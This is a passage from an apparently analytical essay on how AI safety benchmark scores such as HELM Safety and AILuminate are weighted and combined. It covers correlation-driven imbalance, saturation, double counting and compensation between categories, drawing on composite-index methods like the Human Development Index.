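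Two of the remaining indices show how much the data matter. The three dimensions of the 2010 HDI had equal weights and nearly equal ratios, from 0.84 to 0.90. That version introduced the geometric mean, but an arithmetic mean would have been about as balanced, because the dimensions had similar variances and covariances. The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, 2/7, but their ratios were 0.64 and 0.06, because some of the index's components were negatively correlated and partly cancelled each other out.

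### When no weights give the intended balance

A builder who discovers such a mismatch might try to correct it by adjusting the weights. Correlation limits how far this can go. Take two components, A and B, that vary equally and have a correlation of ρ. The composite's correlation with B, divided by its correlation with A, is:

(w_B + ρ × w_A) / (w_A + ρ × w_B)

If tests A and B have a positive correlation ρ and neither has a negative weight, B's correlation with the composite is at least ρ times A's. It reaches that minimum when B has zero weight. With ρ = 0.8, B's squared correlation with the composite is still 64% (0.8²) of A's even if the builder removes B from the formula. To give B half of A's influence, measured by squared correlation, the builder would need to give B a negative weight, which in a safety score would reward a model for failing that test.

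Paruolo and colleagues showed that, when relationships are linear, each target balance of influence has exactly one set of weights that produces it. If that set includes a negative weight, no acceptable solution exists. They ran the calculation on five of their six indices, leaving out the 2010 HDI, and only the Sustainable Society Index could reach its stated balance with positive weights.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) turned this into a set of tools in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*. They estimate the correlation ratio with a statistical model that also gives the estimate's uncertainty. They then split the ratio into the component's own contribution and a part due to its correlation with the other components. To measure the component's own contribution, they predict the component from all the others and estimate how much the composite depends on what the prediction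 misses. If nearly all of the ratio is due to correlation, changing the component's weight will have very little effect. Finally, they search by computer for the weights that bring the ratios, rescaled to add up to 1, as close as possible to the builder's targets.

Their first case was the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries run their oil, gas and mining industries. Its builders gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each.

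| Component | Nominal weight | Actual influence | Weight needed to reach the target | Influence with the best non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.37 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.46 | 0.26 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The best non-negative solution put almost all the weight on reporting practices. The other three components kept most of their influence because they correlate with reporting practices. South Africa fell 31 places under the new weights, so the search is better used to diagnose a problem than to set the weights, as Becker and colleagues also advise.

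The Good Country Index, the second case, averages seven components equally across 125 countries. Peace and security had a weight of 14.3% but an influence of 1.7%, because it was negatively correlated with the other six, and equal influence again required negative weights. In the third case, an index of how well European landscapes retain water, the components were only weakly correlated, and positive weights achieved equal influence exactly. Running this search on the six HELM Safety models would be pointless, because six results are too few to estimate the correlations among five benchmarks. A leaderboard with dozens of models could provide enough results, though several tests of the same trait would run into the limit just described.

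### Saturation and what remains

HELM Safety's imbalance comes mainly from saturation, which occurs when nearly all models score close to the maximum on a test. Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs of it among the top models in 2024 and called for harder benchmarks. By 2026, Stanford HAI found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 overall, and suggested that the benchmarks may be too coarse to show meaningful differences between leading models.

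A test can be saturated for one group of models and still informative for another. Stanford AIMS marks HarmBench as saturated. That is reasonable for a model like GPT-5, which scores 0.98, but HarmBench still separates GPT-5 from Grok-4.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether HELM Safety measures one attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, using all 81 models in version 1.17.0. They left out BBQ, which tests for stereotypes, and the harmless half of XSTest, and counted a response as a pass only if both judge models gave it a perfect score. Average pass rates were between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful XSTest prompts, so they classed all three as saturated. The average on HarmBench was 0.67, which left enough variation for two tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits.

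Stewart and colleagues first tested how many underlying abilities are needed to explain which AI models pass which items. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits. They measured error by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The best single-ability model had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with three abilities, for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, had a log-loss of 0.258 and did better in all five splits. A model with seven abilities, one for each of HarmBench's harm domains, had almost the same log-loss, 0.255. The data therefore rule out a single ability but don't show how many there are.

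Copyright stood out most. Its correlations with the abilities for direct and contextual requests were 0.45 and 0.60, while those two had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Whether a model reproduces a protected text probably depends more on what it memorised in training than on how readily it refuses. But copyright doesn't explain the whole result, because two abilities still predicted better than one after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items (0.278 against 0.293). HarmBench is the most influential part of HELM Safety's composite, and it gives copyright nearly twice the weight of chemical and biological harm (100 of its 400 items against 56).

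The second test was for differential item functioning, where two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of passing an item. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When they matched models on a single refusal score, 13 of 398 items showed a difference, but only one did when they matched separately within direct, contextual and copyright requests. Plausibly, the single score mixes abilities on which the two developers' models differ, so models with the same score don't have the same abilities. But Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the matching scores use the same items that are being tested, so matching could also hide real differences between developers. The groups are also small, and models from one developer share training methods. The first test is much stronger evidence that HarmBench's score combines several things.

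### Why equalising the variances is not a simple cure

The standard way to stop one component from dominating is to standardise, which means rescaling each score by the spread among the models tested:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Standardising gives every component a standard deviation of 1. On the six HELM Safety models, this reduces HarmBench's covariance share from 82% to 26%. The other components' shares range from 11% for XSTest to 26% for AnthropicRedTeam. The shares remain unequal because standardising doesn't change the correlations between components.

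However, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies all differences between scores, including those due to chance. The table compares the spread between models with the typical sampling error of one score, both in percentage points. The item counts come from version 1.17.0, including 999 for BBQ from Stanford AIMS's *BBQ*. For the four benchmarks with graded ratings, the sampling errors are again upper limits.

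| Benchmark | Items | Spread between models | Sampling error | Sampling error after standardising | HarmBench points equal to one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 21.3 | 2.1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 7.7 |
| BBQ | 999 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 10.6 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 995 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 14.5 |
| XSTest | 450 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 17.5 |

HarmBench has the largest sampling error in percentage points but the smallest after standardising. XSTest shows the reverse pattern, with an error of just under one point that is two thirds as large as the whole spread between models. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.16 in the average of the standardised scores. A change of one point on XSTest, little more than one standard error, would close that gap, whereas closing the gap in the plain mean would take six points. As a test becomes more saturated,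 the spread between models approaches pure sampling error, and standardising gives that error as much influence as a real difference.

The last column shows a second problem, which unlimited prompts would not fix. Standardising changes how much a point on each benchmark counts, so one point on XSTest counts as much as 17.5 points on HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points on HarmBench and loses to it by 3 points on XSTest, but after standardising, the 3 points count for almost twice as much as the 27. The two models end up level at 0.58, although Claude leads by 0.970 to 0.914 in the plain mean. Few people would choose that ratio deliberately, particularly since XSTest partly measures excessive caution. The ratio would also change whenever the leaderboard added a model, because the standard deviations depend on which models are in the table. Paruolo and colleagues describe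 the same problem in indices published every year, and add that standardising can work badly when scores are very skewed, as they are near a maximum.

Harder prompts restore variation between models' scores without magnifying noise. On the ordinary HarmBench prompts, Kaiyom and colleagues scored Claude 3 Haiku at 0.913, GPT-4 Turbo at 0.898 and GPT-4o mini at 0.849. After an automated attack had modified the prompts, the scores were 0.625, 0.602 and 0.765, respectively. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 6 points to 16, and GPT-4o mini moved from last place to first. Rescaling the original scores could not have revealed this change, because they did not contain that information.

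## Double counting when groups, categories or benchmarks overlap

Evidence also gains influence when it enters a composite more than once. This double counting can happen at any level. A prompt can belong to two groups, two benchmarks can test the same trait, and an index can include another index that draws on similar tests. Readers can't detect the extra influence from the stated weights, which are the same with or without the overlap.

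### One prompt in several groups

Suppose an evaluator tests how a model talks about different groups, using 100 prompts about women and 50 about Muslims. Twenty prompts are about Muslim women and count in both groups, so there are 130 distinct prompts. The evaluator calculates a violation rate for each group and averages the two rates.

This is a macro average over K groups, so an item in group g, which has n_g items, gets a weight of 1/(K × n_g) from that group. An item that belongs to several groups collects weight from all of them:

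weight of an item = (1 / K) × Σ 1 / n_g, summed over the groups that contain it

A prompt that is only about women has a weight of 1/2 × 1/100, or 0.5%, and a prompt that is only about Muslims has a weight of 1/2 × 1/50, or 1%. A prompt about both groups gets the sum of these weights, 1.5%. The 20 shared prompts make up 15% of the distinct prompts but 30% of the score.

Double counting can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A fails only on 10 prompts shared by both groups, while model B fails on 20 prompts that are only about women. A has half as many failures as B but a higher average failure rate across the two groups. A's group rates are 10% and 20%, which average 15%, while B's are 20% and 0%, which average 10%.

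Overlap also makes the usual error bars too narrow, because the 20 prompts in both groups push both group rates up or down together. If every prompt has the same chance of failure, the variance of the average is proportional to the sum of the squared item weights, which is 0.0095 here. Treating the two rates as independent gives 0.0075 instead, which makes the true standard error about 13% larger than the calculated one.

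Researchers studying toxicity classifiers met this problem before chatbots were common. *Nuanced metrics for measuring unintended bias with real data for text classification* (Borkan et al., 2019) measures classifiers separately for each identity mentioned in Civil Comments, a public set of nearly two million online comments, many with identity labels. A comment that mentions two identities counts in full in the results for both. The paper's main metrics are three versions of AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. The first version uses only comments that mention the identity. The second compares harmless comments that mention it with toxic comments that don't, and a low value means that the classifier treats the identity itself as a sign of toxicity. The third compares toxic comments that mention it with harmless comments that don't.

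A 2019 competition on the Kaggle platform combined these results across identities with a power mean:

M_p = ( (1 / K) × Σ m_g^p )^(1/p), with p = −5

Here m_g is the AUC for identity g. With p = 1 the power mean is the ordinary mean, and as p becomes more negative it approaches the lowest AUC. For two AUCs of 0.95 and 0.80, it gives 0.856, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.875. The power mean gives more weight to the identity with the lowest AUC, but a comment shared by two identities still counts twice.

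WILDS, a 2021 collection of tests of how well models handle shifts in data, divided Civil Comments into 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. It scored a classifier only by its accuracy on its worst group. Because one group determines the score, no comment can count twice, but accuracy on the other 15 groups is ignored. Models A and B tie at 20% under this rule.

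An evaluator who wants to keep an average has several ways to deal with the shared prompts.

| Treatment of the 20 shared prompts | Weight of women only (80) | Weight of Muslims only (30) | Weight of shared (20) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in both groups | 40% | 30% | 30% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Assign to women | 40% | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Assign to Muslims | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
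| Count half in each group | 44% | 38% | 18% | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| Make a third group | 33% | 33% | 33% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Pool all 130 prompts | 62% | 23% | 15% | 7.7% | 15.4% |

Assigning each prompt to one group is simple, and AILuminate does this with its hazard categories. But here the choice of group is arbitrary, and it changes the shared prompts' weight by a factor of two. Assigning prompts about Muslim women to one group also removes them from the other group's rate, where they belong too. Counting each shared prompt as half a prompt in both groups avoids the arbitrary choice. A sensible compromise is to publish the full rate for each group, shared prompts included, and use the half weights only for the overall average.

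### Several benchmarks for one trait

HELM Safety lists the risks that each of its five benchmarks covers. Four of the benchmarks cover violence and three cover discrimination. The table's last column shows the weight each risk would have if each benchmark's 20% weight were split evenly among its listed risks.

| Risk | Benchmarks that cover it | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | BBQ, AnthropicRedTeam, XSTest | 30.7% |
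| Violence | SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, AnthropicRedTeam, XSTest | 25.7% |
| Sexual content | SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam | 14.0% |
| Fraud | HarmBench, XSTest | 11.7% |
| Deception | HarmBench, AnthropicRedTeam | 9.0% |
| Harassment | HarmBench, AnthropicRedTeam | 9.0% |

Discrimination gets more weight than violence, although it appears in fewer benchmarks, because BBQ tests only discrimination. This assumes that each benchmark is split evenly among the risks it covers, since the list doesn't give the number of prompts per risk. Still, weighting the five benchmarks equally clearly gives the six risks very unequal weights.

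Kaiyom and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their different methods as well as the risks they cover, so the four tests of violence could measure four different things. Two recent empirical studies have examined whether safety benchmarks in general measure different things.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates a test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question:

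P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination a controls how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability passes b. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, which gave eight abilities for each model. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between abilities, on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

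| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its scores had correlations between −0.77 and −0.67 with those two. In a plain average of all eight benchmarks, a model that became stricter would tend to gain on three and lose on one. Adding another benchmark like HarmBench would give strictness more weight in the average but add little new information.

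Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the ranking from an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which points in the opposite direction from the other two. The rank correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three pointed towards strictness. The reversed average is easier to estimate because it measures only strictness, but a model that refused every request would get the top score. The higher correlation is therefore no reason to use the reversed average as a safety score.

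The number of factors is less certain than the contrast between refusal and over-refusal. Some of the study's criteria favoured two factors, and the study reports only "at least two" as robust. The factors also correspond to the scoring methods in the table. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by phrase matching, and AdvBench was grouped with Health-ORSC rather than HarmBench, even though AdvBench and HarmBench both test refusal of harmful requests. The "contextual harm" factor may therefore partly reflect the scoring method.

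In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and labeled each benchmark by the concept it claims to measure. Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked models similarly, as they should if the labels are reliable. But among safety benchmarks about refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, correlations within a label varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

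Two benchmarks may correlate because they share a format or because they measure the same concept. In a regression comparing these explanations, sharing a format (multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, or free text scored by a language model) had a coefficient of 0.275, and sharing a concept had one of 0.138. When format was reduced to whether a language model judged the answers, its coefficient was 0.526 and concept had no positive effect. Similarly, in tests of bias, results for race and gender within one benchmark agreed more closely than results for gender from two different benchmarks.

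This matters for HELM Safety because four of its five benchmarks use the same kind of judge. A bias in the judges, such as a preference for one style of refusal, would affect all four scores, which carry 80% of the composite's weight. For the fifth benchmark, BBQ, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy, which HELM uses, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This is plausible because many BBQ passages don't contain the answer to the question, and a model that reasons badly can pick a person's name without relying on a stereotype. BBQ supplies about two thirds of the implied weight on discrimination in the table above, so much of that weight may go to reasoning.

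One of the two studies found near-duplicate safety benchmarks, and the other found weak correlations between benchmarks with the same label. These findings can both be true if labels are a poor guide to overlap. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test refusal and are nearly interchangeable, but a third benchmark with the same label can measure something else. Desai and colleagues also found the conflict between refusal and over-refusal. They compared the AUC for predicting held-out responses using one shared ability with the AUC using a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities improved AUC by 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and by 0.062 for pairs of one refusal and one over-refusal benchmark, the largest gain for any pairing of concepts.

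Components can also overlap because of how a builder defines them. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) combines four sub-scores into a composite for 12 models. One sub-score is the success rate of jailbreak attacks, and another is that rate minus the success rate of plain harmful requests. The jailbreak rates range from 9.4% to 70.8%, but the plain rates range only from 1.8% to 16.8%, so subtracting them changes little, and the two sub-scores correlate at 0.996. Pal acknowledges that the composite counts attack success twice and presents it as descriptive only. Each sub-score has a nominal weight of one quarter, so attack success has about half of the total weight.

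### Composites inside composites

If an index includes another composite, a test can enter the index both directly and through that composite. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding the products gives the test's total nominal weight. For example, HarmBench has a weight of 1/5 in HELM Safety. If an index averaged a model's HELM Safety score with a separate HarmBench result, HarmBench's total weight would be 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/5), or 60%.

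The AI Safety Index has a milder version of this problem. Its Summer 2026 edition has nine indicators for current harms, and four of them are composites of benchmark results: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, the Center for AI Safety's risk scores, and TrustLLM, which averages six dimensions from truthfulness to privacy. All four include some test of whether models refuse harmful requests or resist attacks. If the nine indicators counted equally, the four composites would make up 44% of the domain and 7.4% of a company's overall grade. The Future of Life Institute fixes no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who noticed the overlap could treat the four as one piece of evidence, but readers can't tell whether any reviewer did.

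Across the eight companies with published results, the six pairwise correlations between the four composites range from 0.67 to 0.87, after reversing the Center for AI Safety's scores so that higher is safer. Much of this apparent overlap comes from Mistral, which has the worst average on all four. Without it, the correlations range from about 0.31 to 0.67. Eight models are too few to establish whether these composites are redundant.

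Nesting also hides mistakes and odd choices in the inner scores from anyone who sees only the company's final grade. The institute's table gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a BBQ score of 0.00 and a HELM Safety average of 0.87. The mean of all five benchmarks is 0.70, and 0.87 is the mean of the other four. BBQ offers three answers, so random guessing would score about a third, and 0.00 almost certainly reflects a failed run or answers in the wrong format. Leaving it out makes sense, but Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also well below chance and is included. Mistral's average is 0.67 and would be about 0.80 without it. In the AIR-Bench table, Gemini's average is 0.77 although its four category scores run from 0.81 to 0.85, so the average can't be a weighted mean of those scores.

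### When correlated tests deserve separate weights

The OECD handbook starts with the simple case of two collinear indicators, where one can be calculated exactly from the other. The single dimension they measure then has the sum of their weights. Builders often try to avoid this double counting by keeping only weakly correlated indicators or by reducing the weights of correlated ones. But correlation alone doesn't prove double counting, because different measures of the same broad subject nearly always correlate to some degree. This approach therefore needs a threshold for how much correlation is too much.

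The handbook also warns against reducing weights just because indicators look redundant. In its example, an index of how ready firms are for electronic business, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The two indicators could still measure different aspects of adopting technology and each deserve a full weight. The OECD says builders should consider what the indicators mean as well as their correlation.

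Desai and colleagues raise a related point with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. These signs make up the baby's condition, so each belongs in the total whether or not it correlates with the others. The questions in a personality questionnaire, by contrast, are all supposed to reflect one trait, and a repeated question adds nothing new.

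Whether the weights in a safety score should account for correlation between categories depends on the score's purpose. If the score estimates expected harm, the weights should depend only on prevalence and harm per failure. Models that help with fraud may usually help with weapons too, but the victims are different people and both harms count, so it would be a mistake to reduce the weight of fraud because it correlates with weapons.

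If a composite score is meant to reflect harm in the world, four benchmarks that test for violence should share one weight, because the number of benchmarks doesn't change how much harm violence causes. If the score is meant to measure a trait, such as a general tendency to refuse, even tests about different harms can count the same trait more than once. Readers can't tell which overlaps are a problem unless the builders state the score's purpose.

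### Ways to share the weight

Deleting a redundant benchmark removes the extra weight but also discards data. A second independent test of the same trait reduces random error even if the two tests share a single weight. Most other remedies therefore keep all the benchmarks and limit the combined influence of those that overlap.

**Cluster weights.** The builder sorts benchmarks into groups, averages within each group and then averages the groups. For example, HELM Safety could treat its four judge-scored benchmarks as one cluster and BBQ as another. BBQ's weight would rise from 20% to 50%, and the others would drop to 12.5% each. GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.982 to 0.970 in the published mean, but they tie at 0.978 with these weights. This change makes the composite a worse measure of safety if BBQ largely measures reasoning. Cluster weighting gives more weight to a benchmark that is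 alone in its group, whether it is alone because it covers a neglected harm or because it doesn't measure safety very well.

Clustering also requires sharp boundaries, which the data may not have. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65, so builders could disagree about whether to merge them. OR-Bench-Hard would probably need its own cluster, since averaging it with HarmBench would hide the conflict between them.

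**Factor scores.** Factor analysis can replace the separate benchmark scores with an estimate of each model's position on each underlying factor. If the builder then weights the factors equally, duplicates automatically share a weight. But many builders use only the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance, and this makes double counting worse. If two of three standardised tests are positively correlated and the third is uncorrelated with either, this component puts equal weight on the correlated pair and zero on the third test. A builder could therefore remove a harm from the score entirely by adding near-copies of a test for another harm. The OECD handbook lists this as a weakness of the method, along with its sensitivity to small samples and to data revisions.

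Similarity weights avoid hard boundaries by letting each benchmark share weight with others in proportion to how similar they are. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out the theory. Given a distance between every two tasks, a weighting rule should be symmetric, continuous and "clone-proof", so that near-identical tasks share weight instead of each adding more. The setting includes adversaries, which matters if a developer can propose tests for a benchmark that will rank its own models.

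Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tried a version of this idea on real scores. They turned a description of each benchmark into a vector, measured the distance d between vectors, and converted it into a similarity that is 1 for identical descriptions and falls towards 0:

k(d) = exp(−d² / (2h²))

The constant h sets how quickly similarity fades. A benchmark's density is the sum of its similarities to all benchmarks, including itself, and its weight is proportional to 1 divided by its density. With two identical benchmarks and one unrelated one, the densities are 2, 2 and 1, so the weights are 25%, 25% and 50%. If the first two have a similarity of 0.5, the weights are 29%, 29% and 43%.

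Lin and Lin tested the rule on developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies and recalculated the ranking. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with similarity weights, although one model still moved by 44 places under similarity weights. Hard clusters based on the same descriptions did almost as well, with an average move of 0.88 places.

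The advantage of similarity weights depended on how many models had results for the copies. Lin and Lin also ran tests in which only some of the models with a result on the original benchmark had results on the four copies as well. When half of them did, the average shift was 0.71 places with similarity weights and 1.20 with equal weights. Similarity weights also did better at three quarters, but slightly worse at one quarter, with a shift of 0.76 places against 0.68. This is because five identical benchmarks each get a fifth of a normal weight, so a model with a result only on the original has a fifth of the intended weight on that subject. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating the densities separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it had results for, which reduced the shift from 0.76 to 0.15. An index built from developers' own reports would need this correction, but HELM Safety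 normally would not, because it runs every model on every benchmark.

Stability under copying is a limited test because real leaderboards don't include five exact copies of a benchmark. When Lin and Lin used the rankings to predict results on held-out benchmarks, similarity weights were not clearly better than equal weights. Their rule also relies on benchmark descriptions, and it is doubtful that this would work for safety. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same stated concept often rank models differently, so the rule could reduce the weight of tests that measure different things. It would also treat HarmBench and SORRY-Bench as separate if their descriptions emphasised different details. Results from a few dozen models would better show which tests behave alike, and reading the prompts would show whether they concern the same harm.

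## Whether good results in one category can offset bad results in another

Compensation means that a good result on one component offsets a bad result on another. A weighted mean always allows this, at a constant rate. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) gives the example of an environmental index in which clean air makes up for a loss of drinking water. Similarly, a model that complied with every HarmBench request would still score 0.80 overall on HELM Safety if it were perfect on the other four benchmarks.

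Other formulas limit compensation or rule it out. The table applies four rules to Grok-4's HELM Safety scores, which are 0.40 on HarmBench and 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97 on the other benchmarks. In the formulas, k is the number of components and Π is the product over all of them. The last two columns show how much the overall score rises for each extra point on HarmBench, Grok-4's worst benchmark, and on XSTest, its best.

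| Rule | Formula | Overall score | Rise per point on HarmBench | Rise per point on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Σ s_c / k | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | (Π s_c)^(1/k) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Harmonic mean | k / Σ (1 / s_c) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | lowest s_c | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

If Grok-4 lost one point on HarmBench, it would have to gain one point on XSTest to keep the same arithmetic mean, 2.4 points to keep the same geometric mean, and 5.9 points to keep the same harmonic mean. If the composite were the minimum of the two scores, no gain on XSTest could make up for the loss. All four rules are power means, as is the formula from the toxicity competition, so a builder can choose any degree of compensation between those of the arithmetic mean and the minimum.

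With pass thresholds, by contrast, a model passes only if s_c ≥ t_c for every component, where t_c is the lowest acceptable score. With a threshold of 0.90 on each benchmark, Grok-4 fails because of its HarmBench score alone. Differences above the thresholds have no effect, so a model that scores 0.90 on every benchmark gets the same result as one with perfect scores. Thresholds can also differ between categories. Vidgen and colleagues considered fixed cutoffs for MLCommons v0.5 and expected to need different ones for hazards as grave as child abuse material, but they found little evidence on where to set any cutoff.

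These formulas assume that higher scores are safer. With violation rates, the lowest value is the best result, so a geometric mean favours the best categories instead of penalising the worst. A model with a rate of 6% on weapons and 0% in eleven other categories would have a geometric mean of 0%, a perfect score. Converting the rates to shares of safe responses (0.94 and eleven scores of 1.00) avoids this problem, but then the choice of mean hardly matters. The geometric mean is equivalent to a violation rate of 0.51%, against 0.50% for the arithmetic mean. When every score is close to 1, only using the lowest score or setting a threshold does much to limit how far good results offset bad ones.

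### Two overall grades at MLCommons

MLCommons has tried both allowing full offsetting and allowing none. In v0.5 of its benchmark, the worst of the seven category grades became the overall grade, so good results in other categories could not make up for it. This cautious rule fits the view of Vidgen and colleagues that a good result shows only that the test found no weakness, not that the system is safe.

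Five of the 13 systems received an overall grade of high risk, four moderate risk and four moderate-low risk. Three of the five had the worst grade in all seven categories, so they would also have been high risk if the overall grade had been their most frequent or best category grade. The other two did better in at least one category, but this didn't improve their overall grade.

AILuminate v1.0 instead grades the violation rate over all responses, so good results in one category can fully offset bad results in another. The next table shows how a hypothetical system would do under each rule, with 1,000 prompts in each v0.5 category. The reference column uses the category rates that Vidgen and colleagues published and treats them as the results of a single model.

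| Category | Unsafe responses | Reference model | Ratio | Grade under v0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | Moderate-low risk |
| Hate | 4 | 13 | 0.31 | Moderate-low risk |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 15 | 3 | 5.00 | High risk |
| Non-violent crimes | 2 | 7 | 0.29 | Moderate-low risk |
| Sex-related crimes | 9 | 30 | 0.30 | Moderate-low risk |
| Suicide and self-harm | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | Moderate-low risk |
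| Violent crimes | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | Moderate-low risk |
| All | 36 | 76 | 0.47 | High risk |

Under the v0.5 rule, the weapons result makes the system high risk, the worst of five grades. Under the v1.0 rule, the system's overall ratio of 0.47 places it in "Very Good", the second best of five. The system could fail on 92 weapons prompts, about 31 times as many as the reference model, and still be graded "Good".

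Even at the top grade, good results in some categories can offset bad results in another. A system can give 12 unsafe responses in the official set of 12,000 and still be graded "Excellent". If all 12 were about weapons, the violation rate in that category would be 1.2%.

The hypothetical system's AILuminate grade for weapons would be "Poor", so anyone who reads the hazard grades would see the problem. But the non-technical buyers MLCommons designed the overall grade for are probably the least likely to read them.

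Ghosh and colleagues explain how the pooled grade works but not why it replaced the worst-grade rule, and their list of possible improvements to the grading doesn't mention the old rule. Measurement error could be one reason for the change. Ghosh and colleagues expect mistakes by the evaluator models to be the largest source of error and warn that a result's error band can span several grades. The worst of 12 such grades could easily come from an evaluator's mistakes in one category. That would be a reasonable objection to the old rule, but MLCommons could have addressed it without letting good results fully offset bad ones, by setting a limit for each category with an allowance for error.

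### The Human Development Index after 2010

In 2010, UNDP switched the Human Development Index (HDI) from the arithmetic to the geometric mean of its three scores, which made it harder for a high score in one area to offset a low score in another.

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), of the UNDP office that produces the index, explain the change in *Measuring Wellbeing*. Under the old formula, the priority a country should give to health didn't depend on how bad its health was. They wanted good results in one dimension to partly offset bad results in another, because a disabled person can partly make up for difficulty in communicating with more education or money. But they wanted to limit this, since schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. The geometric mean is a compromise between the arithmetic mean and the minimum.

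They also cite a technical advantage of the geometric mean, which is that multiplying one component by a constant doesn't change the ranking, because every country's score is multiplied by the same factor. In Decancq and Lugo's example, the order of Ann's and Bob's arithmetic scores depended on the population's medians. With a geometric mean, Bob is ahead whatever the medians are, because his 50 years × $2,000 is more than Ann's 90 years × $1,000.

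But the new mean also changed how the index traded one component against another. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for one year less of life expectancy. The answer follows from the formula for each mean:

arithmetic: value of a year = Y × ln(Y_max / Y_min) / (L_max − L_min)

geometric: value of a year = Y × ln(Y / Y_min) / (L − L_min)

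Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and the subscripts mark the bounds that UNDP uses for rescaling. In 2010 these were $163 and $108,211 for income, and 20 and 83.2 years for life expectancy. With these bounds, a year of life is worth about 10% of average income in every country under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, its worth depends on how far the country's income and life expectancy are above their minimums. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) gives Zimbabwe's income as $176, barely above the minimum, so the logarithm in the formula is 0.08 for Zimbabwe under the geometric mean, compared with 6.5 under the arithmetic mean.

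Ravallion calculated that the Human Development Index (HDI), using a geometric mean, implicitly valued an extra year of life in Zimbabwe at $0.51 of annual income. The arithmetic formula with the same bounds gives about $18. In the richest countries, the geometric formula gave about $9,000, over 17,000 times as much as in Zimbabwe, although average income was only 460 times as high. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but 8 of 169 countries. A policy that raised incomes in Zimbabwe by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would raise the country's HDI.

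This happened because a geometric mean is most sensitive to its lowest component, which in Zimbabwe was income. The lowest component isn't always the most important one. In a safety score, it could be a test of excessive caution. If a model scored 0.60 on that test and 0.98 on weapons, gaining one point on the caution test would raise the geometric mean as much as gaining 1.6 points on weapons.

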